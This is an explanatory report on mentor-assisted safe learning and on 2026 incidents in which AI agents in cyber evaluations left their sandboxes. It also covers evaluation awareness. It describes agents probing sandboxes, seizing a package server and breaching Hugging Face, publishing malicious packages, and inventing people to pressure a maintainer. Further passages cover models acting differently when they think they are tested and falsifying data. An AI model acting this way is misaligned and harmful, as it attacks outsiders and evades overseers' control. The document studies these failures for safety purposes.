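2. Make it also ask whenever the state is further than $\varepsilon$ from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. Each remaining mistake then adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$.
3. Show that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe this reliably also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If the total extra risk is $R$, the regret is at most about $RT$, because the learner's states stay close to those the mentor would have reached.

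For a one-dimensional state and a task of a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' choices give about 32,000 random questions and a distance $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 32 mistakes. With $L = 1$, these mistakes add a total risk of about 0.03, so the regret is about 32,000.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

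where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The exponent approaches 1 quickly as $n$ grows.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until 10% need a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 9/10 | 250,000 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10²² |

In ten dimensions, covering a region one unit wide with answers 0.001 apart would take about $10^{30}$ questions. The algorithm therefore uses a distance of about 0.28, which allows much riskier mistakes. The regret bound also contains a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million steps. Even in one dimension, the bound guarantees little for a task of that length.

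Plaut and colleagues say the result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes environment without resets. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve the bounds, because the mentor's answers would no longer have to cover the whole space.

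The learner doesn't need to know $L$. With SafeOpt, too low a value of $L$ could lead directly to an unsafe trial. Here the algorithm behaves the same way whatever the true $L$ is, though the guarantee weakens in proportion to $L$. The learner does need to know which class the mentor's policy belongs to and be able to measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones.

### Doing better than the mentor

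Plaut and colleagues' learner never sees rewards, so it cannot tell when the mentor's choice is poor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how a learner that knows the rewards can surpass an imperfect mentor (called an "advisor" in the paper). For this to work, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability in every state.

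Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's habits. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor.

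Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under the first, the engineer sometimes opens valve A and sometimes valve B, and under the second, only A. The technician may open A but has to delegate when the plan calls for B. If the engineer then opens B, the second hypothesis is false. From then on the technician can open B without delegating, and can do so every time if B is the better valve. If the engineer opens B one time in ten, ruling out the second hypothesis takes ten delegations on average.

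For a planning horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's bounds give a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With 100 hypotheses, both figures are 1,000 times as large, and the regret bound exceeds the total possible reward. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner with finitely many states could eventually ask about each one, whereas a real agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice.

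### Recognizing when to ask

A mentor can help only if the learner notices that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game where a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert program what to do next.

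Asking for help when it was unsure of its next action improved the agent's results. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked only about as well as asking at random.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. One that received the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which received only the agent's internal state, asked mostly near ledges, wherever the coin was. The researchers concluded that the internal state probably didn't represent the coin, since the coin's position had never mattered in training. A learner whose internal state omits the coin can't notice that the coin has moved. The distance rule in the proofs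 fails in the same way if the description of a state omits whatever has become dangerous.

Language models represent far more of their surroundings, but many still ask at the wrong time. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models of early 2026 passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask a simulated human. The gaps often became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the instructions. Training can help. A smaller model rewarded for well-aimed questions asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

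Those tasks tested judgment about missing information, and a wrong guess did no lasting harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included irreversible actions in simulated environments. It used 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, and the agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for acting at random. Some agents asked too late. For example, an agent might cancel a traveler's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents' skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to their ability to tell when to stop.

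### Wrong, slow or missing mentors

Most of these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the task, a learner with no regret can have the same chance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no mentor that is almost always safe.

A mentor who is safe when working alone may be unsafe when taking over from someone else. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of what others did. An engineer who would never let a boiler run dry may have no experience handling one that is already dry.

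The proofs also assume that the mentor answers before the next action is due. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines purchasing tasks in which the human is not always available. The agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that meets an unstated deadline. It can search documents or calculate costs while it waits for an answer, but a driver in a skid can't wait. Even a mentor who is always available may not have enough time. At one minute each, 32,000 answers would take about 530 hours, and 530,000 would take more than four years of full-time work.

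Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the problem is transferring it to the algorithm. But somebody had to acquire that knowledge, often at some risk. Engineers can warn a technician about overheated boiler plates partly because the Franklin Institute blew up boilers in a quarry. Asking still reduces the total danger, since many later learners can use the results of one experiment.

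Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring with bringing up a child. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, which might break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to try. This works because the parents already know roughly what is dangerous.

For a new kind of system, there may be nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues want to study learners that have no mentor and instead learn from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as someone might become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their current model doesn't include such experiences, and this approach wouldn't help with a system that fails without warning. A developer with a new AI model can ask security experts how much damage a particular cyberattack would do, but the experts have no experience with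 the model, so they can't say for certain whether it could carry out the attack.

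## When testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities does harm

Nobody knows in advance what a new model can do, so its developer has to test it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation for cyberattacks, testers typically give the model a computer, some tools and a target, and see whether it can break in. Many of these tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the tester hides secret data on another machine for the model to retrieve. A model that chooses one action after another without a person directing it is called an *agent*, and one attempt at a task is called a *run*.

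The developer wants to know the most the model could do, because this determines what safeguards it needs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model has an ability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model might succeed with more time, other tools or better instructions. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this difficulty in June when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities by testing alone.

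### Why informative tests are risky

Companies protect released models with *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and outputs and block dangerous ones. A cyber test with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers. When Anthropic ran its released models' classifiers over the records of three cyber tests, the classifiers all reacted to the opening instructions, which asked for an attack, so the tests would have ended at the start. But classifiers can fail, and a developer can't judge how good they have to be without knowing what the model could do without them, so testers switch them off.

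But safeguards also prevent accidents. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI tried the same kind of test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In these early experiments, these safeguards could reduce the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold.

Testers also try to make the setting realistic. A human attacker can look things up online and download tools, so a model without internet access may fail at something it could do in practice. But a connection that lets the model fetch tools may also let it reach strangers' computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that cyber tests commonly include realistic details, so a target that looks real doesn't clearly show the model that it has left the exercise.

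Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, also adds to the risk. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox, the computing environment meant to contain it. Very hard tasks had a similar effect. The test OpenAI was using, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on a message board they had improvised.

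Testers can't just drop such tasks, because they need tasks that a model fails to find the upper limit of its ability, and a task that no model has ever solved may be impossible. In an ExploitGym task, the model has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that it isn't always easy to determine whether a flaw can be exploited. So the tasks that would show the limit of a model's ability are also the most likely to make it look for a way around the test.

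### How the agents reached real systems

OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep agents off the internet. Agents could fetch software packages only through an internal server. In May 2026, some agents in training needed files they couldn't get for their tasks, and they began leaving each other notes on that server. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

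A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it could continue. The agents kept using the server heavily until it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI found only then that they had gained administrator rights. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

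The agents were back on the internet the next day. They then exploited another, previously unknown flaw in the server's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 machines or processes of a live service, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked.

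Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. On 23 July, the first day of the search, Anthropic found signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations. It found three incidents, involving six runs, among the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. The agents therefore did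 not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to enter more of that company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

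In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undiscovered since January, about seven months. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the earlier intrusions either. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

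Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organizations that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test.

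CyberScoop reported that a private cybersecurity tester disclosed a similar case at about the same time. The three cases with detailed public accounts differ in how the agents got out and how long it took anyone to notice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Given on purpose |
| Extent | About 700 agents in the attack | Four incidents, seven runs | 19 actions in 10 runs |
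| Known harm | Parts of Hugging Face compromised | Several organizations' systems compromised | None found |
| Time until the tester understood | About nine days | Up to seven months | About three days |

### Why the counts do not form an experiment

In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. The difference doesn't mean that either AISI's way of testing or the models it tested are 2,000 times as dangerous.

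AISI ran one difficult challenge with recent models and openly gave them internet access. Anthropic's figure covers many tasks and several generations of models, which were told they had no internet access. AISI listed every action beyond the limits of the test, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into somebody's systems. By Anthropic's definition, AISI's most serious case might not have counted, because the maintainer rejected the code.

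The runs also influenced each other. OpenAI's agents recruited one another on the message board, so far fewer than 700 of the 700 attackers decided independently to attack. At AISI, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 had nine problem runs in 43 attempts, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says that the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the gap between the models might have been much smaller if that agent had given up early.

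Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from its own cases for similar reasons. The three models in its July report responded differently to signs that their targets were real, and the newest one stopped. But each model had a different task and saw different evidence.

To make a proper comparison, testers would give the same model the same task many times and randomly vary one thing, such as whether the instructions forbid attacks on outsiders. But doing this on the real internet would mean deliberately repeating the dangerous part of the test.

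Even a low rate of harm per run can add up to a considerable risk when testers run a test thousands of times. If each run had an independent chance of one in 23,500 of harming an outsider, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of harming at least one. The risk for any particular test could be much higher or lower, because four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise with an unlucky choice of name.

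### Poor containment or a dangerous kind of test?

In its July report, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had been instructed to attack, and the instructions described the environment incorrectly. On this view, the remedy is to check that test environments are cut off from the internet. Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it has since concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed.

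That explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the server software knew about. A better sandbox might have held, but how strong a sandbox must be depends on how good the model is at breaking out, which is close to what a cyber test is meant to measure.

Still, OpenAI could have done better without knowing the agents' exact abilities, because it had two warnings. After the first, it let the evaluation continue. After the second, it repaired the weaknesses it had found and started again. Those repairs weren't enough, because the agents had shown that they could find new flaws in such a server and would use them, and this was still true on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communications,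 and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

AISI's case supports the opposing view, that realistic tests of capable agents are dangerous in themselves. Nobody had misconfigured the network, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Some instructions were faulty and made the challenge seem impossible to solve as intended. But agents also acted against outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

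Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. AISI similarly attributes it to an agent pursuing its assigned task by means its operators hadn't intended. In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as intended or respect its limits, had contributed. It also insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

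One of AISI's two statements is about why an agent attacks outsiders and the other is about what happens when it tries, so they are not a compromise between the views.

The incidents required both a model that misbehaved and a sandbox it could escape. Either one without the other may do no harm.

The harder question is whether testers can seal the sandbox and still learn what they need. In all three cases, the testers could have answered their question without any contact with outsiders. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, which a sealed machine can show. Anthropic's exercises had fictional targets. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. To that extent, the cases support the view that the testers needed better isolation.

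Other questions are harder to test in a sealed network. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could get past the staff of a well-defended company. The network can contain copies of the company's computers, but actors or programs would have to stand in for the employees, and they may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Even a limited connection to the outside can be a weakness. OpenAI's package server was meant to let agents get software without contacting the internet directly, but it became their main way out.

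### What the tests taught and what they cost

The attack on Hugging Face showed, as the planned test could not have, that agents could find unknown flaws, work together for days and break into a real company's defended systems. The maker of the server software also learned of several flaws and could repair them. But nobody had chosen the timing or scale of the attack, much as nobody chooses those of a burst in an adaptive controller. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials, although it had never agreed to take part. OpenAI had to rebuild some of its own systems, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

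Anthropic's incidents revealed much less about the limits of its models' abilities. Claude used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, which a sealed exercise could have tested just as well. Anthropic did learn about its models' conduct, but in the process the models intruded into several organizations' systems. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that the models would behave this badly, and it has since added tests for such behavior.

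AISI's test seems to have struck the best balance between learning and harm, since AISI observed agents trying to deceive real people and found no lasting harm. But that outcome is a poor measure of the risk it took. AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the malicious code, which could then have reached everyone who used the project. Anyone deciding whether to repeat the test should consider that possibility.

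Not testing can also do harm. A developer who doesn't know what a model can do may release it with weak safeguards or withhold a harmless one. Some users also work without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for the partners who have access to it, so its behavior in a test without them is directly relevant to its real use.

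Canceling the tests also wouldn't have removed the danger at OpenAI, because its agents first reached the internet in May, during training. A capable model has opportunities to do harm whenever a company trains it with tools or lets staff use it, even if nobody is measuring its abilities. A test at least gives the company a reason to watch the model. This argument is weaker if the company is also willing to stop training the model, as OpenAI eventually did.

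Developers can also usually postpone a test instead of cancelling it. If they delay it for a few weeks while engineers check the sandbox, they have to base decisions on older results in the meantime. If OpenAI had waited after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing, it would have lost little more than it did by shutting the evaluation down on 20 July.

### What the testers changed

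All three organizations suspended tests. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and did not let less risky cyber evaluations restart automatically. Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cyber evaluations by 31 August, under new rules. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations, after pausing the riskiest ones and tightening its controls.

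Anthropic now wants every set of instructions to state which targets and actions are allowed. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a tester leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a model given the false claim may conclude that whatever it has reached must be part of the simulation. Testers should also confirm that a task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one outside the test environment. Checking this is easier for exercises that the testers built themselves than for tasks at the limit of what any model can do.

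Instructions help only if the model follows them, so the testers strengthened isolation too. Under Anthropic's rules, a cyber test has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model, which runs on other computers. OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two independent layers of network controls, so one unknown flaw should not be enough to let an agent out. AISI requires testers to justify internet access each time.

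Before a large evaluation, Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox. The testers first let it look for weaknesses in a description of the sandbox. Then they have it attempt a real escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This resembles the outward search from a safe set, because the testers learn about the inner sandbox while the outer one still contains the model. It doesn't give the same guarantee, because a failed escape shows only that the model didn't find a way out on that attempt, and it might find one in a later run with more time.

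The testers also began monitoring evaluations as they run. Anthropic's monitor can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI extended its monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But an alert alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI had one on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Liaw and Plaut's learner follows a similar rule, abstaining when conditions are too unfamiliar.

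Anthropic's own incidents happened in an outside firm's environment, so it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. This closes a gap, but it also gives Anthropic more say over how outsiders test its models. If an evaluator thinks a test needs internet access, for example, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

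The companies also let outsiders examine what had gone wrong, as METR had urged after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, so it can't confirm that the reforms work. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI also planned a METR review.

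Such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, the removals weren't important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. A later review on another subject, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had tighter limits. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

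The new precautions make the tests less informative in some respects. If a monitor ends a run when an agent first leaves the permitted area, the tester doesn't learn how far the agent would have got. A list of forbidden targets may also restrain a model in a way that a criminal's instructions would not, and a model on a sealed network can't use tools that an attacker could download. A failure under these conditions is even weaker evidence of the model's limits. AISI hopes to keep some realism by allowing only selected connections, but each one is another path to secure.

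## Whether simulations, weaker models or altered models can replace the real test

The precautions that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted all put more distance between the model and the real internet. A tester could go further and let the model act only in a simulation, or could test a weaker or specially altered model in its place. These substitutes work only if the behavior they produce matches what the original model would do in the real situation, or differs from it in a way the tester knows. A flight simulator that makes every landing 10% too easy is still useful to an instructor who knows that figure. If the tester doesn't know how the substitute's behavior relates to the model's real behavior, they can't determine the real behavior, however many substitute tests they run.

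### How evaluation awareness breaks the condition

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model takes its situation for a test, $h_T$ the rate at which it does harm in those runs, and $h_R$ the rate in all other runs. Its overall rate of harm is

$$a\,h_T + (1-a)\,h_R$$

The tester measures this rate in a simulation, where $a$ may be large, but wants to know the rate in real use, where $a$ is usually small. Suppose two models each suspect a test in 80% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones.

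| Model | Harm if it suspects a test | Harm if it does not | Harm in simulation | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful when watched | 0% | 20% | 4% | 19% |
| Careless with what it thinks is fake | 40% | 0% | 32% | 2% |

A developer who relied on the simulation would release the wrong model. The second model isn't safe either, because its good record depends on recognizing when a situation is real. If it mistook 90% of real situations for tests, it would do harm in 36% of them.

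Several system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now report how often models show awareness of being evaluated. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, counted the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated. OpenAI made a similar count when it replayed its employees' past coding tasks with new models. Anthropic instead uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts the runs in which awareness seems to have shaped a real choice. The Anthropic figures below come from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

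| Model | Setting | Share of runs with awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits | 35% |
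| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | 43% |

The three methods count different things, so only figures from the same method are comparable. In each, the newer model has the higher rate.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra showed high awareness of being tested. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100.

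A rate of awareness doesn't show how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives neither. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) estimates the effect for a related model in a small experiment. Models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative.

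Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did better in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its score substantially in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior also named a purpose, so the two findings are compatible.

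Tests of ability can also mislead when a model recognizes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, given a hard search question, worked out which published test the question came from and decrypted the answers. A tester who saw only the score would have overestimated the model's skill at searching.

Most of these rates also depend on the model writing down its suspicion that it is being tested. In passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may only have stopped writing down its suspicion.

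### Anthropic's second reading of its incidents

In its July report on the incidents in which Claude attacked real systems, Anthropic said the models believed the instructions and so treated real companies as part of the exercise. If this were right, the models would be like the careless one in the first table, and the remedy would be to tell them truthfully where they are.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

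During the incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package while insisting that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later took each output the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed it, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The fresh copies classified 79% of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

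Some of this difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not been told they were in a simulation, and anyone told so would discount realistic details. But that person should discount such details less as signs of a real setting accumulate. If someone starts out 99.9% sure of being in a simulation and then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely in the real world, the chance of a simulation falls to about 50%. A good enough replica would produce all ten signs together, so the signs aren't fully independent. Still, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

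*Resampling* gave more direct evidence about causes. The researchers take the record of an incident up to some point, change one detail, let the model continue from there many times, and compare its actions with those from the unchanged record. They inserted evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the harmful package. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the attacks, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent.

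The model's beliefs did affect its behavior when it had no room for doubt. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one. It therefore seems to have continued as long as any doubt remained. Having already continued also made it less likely to stop. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it immediately in 90% of runs, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading the reminder.

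The same method produced different results for the other two models. Claude Opus 4.7 had generally recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Proof that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

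Most of what remained under the notice on the site was reading rather than attacking.

The internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognized a real company, and the July report described this as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original result may have been luck. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is true. When the model was given a command for ending a broken task without penalty, however, it always used the command within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

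Anthropic also questioned the models partway through. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of unexpressed doubts, but these tools can produce false results, and Anthropic does not base its conclusion on them.

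Resampling comes close to the controlled experiment that would be too dangerous to run on the real internet. Everything after the edit happens in a simulation, so nobody outside can be hurt, and because each comparison varies one detail, an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. But resampling needs an existing record to start from, so someone must already have let a model do the harm or come close to it. The model also starts in the middle of its own bad behavior and may continue partly because of that, so the percentages don't show how often it would get into such a situation.

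### Rebuilding the situation from the start

To find that out, Anthropic ran its own models through whole scenarios in which another AI model simulated the rest of the world. The first scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, which the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a stranger's system. In the second, the model had an ordinary programming task that it could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

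| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic treats these percentages with caution, mainly because in every harmful run of the first scenario, the model had written that something around it was fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after they had correctly described the environment as a simulation. A model that harms only what it correctly identifies as fake may do no harm in real use.

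This is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 made the same claim in the incident and was wrong. In terms of the earlier formula, the replication gives a fair idea of $h_T$ but little information about how often a model would mistake a real situation for a test. Splitting the runs by what the model claimed doesn't solve the problem, because a model with biased reasoning may call a situation fake precisely when it is already inclined to go ahead.

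Anthropic has other doubts. The model simulating the environment tries to provoke bad behavior, which probably raises the rates. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real use. The exact ranking of the models may depend on details of the setup, though Mythos 5's lead in the first scenario is large.

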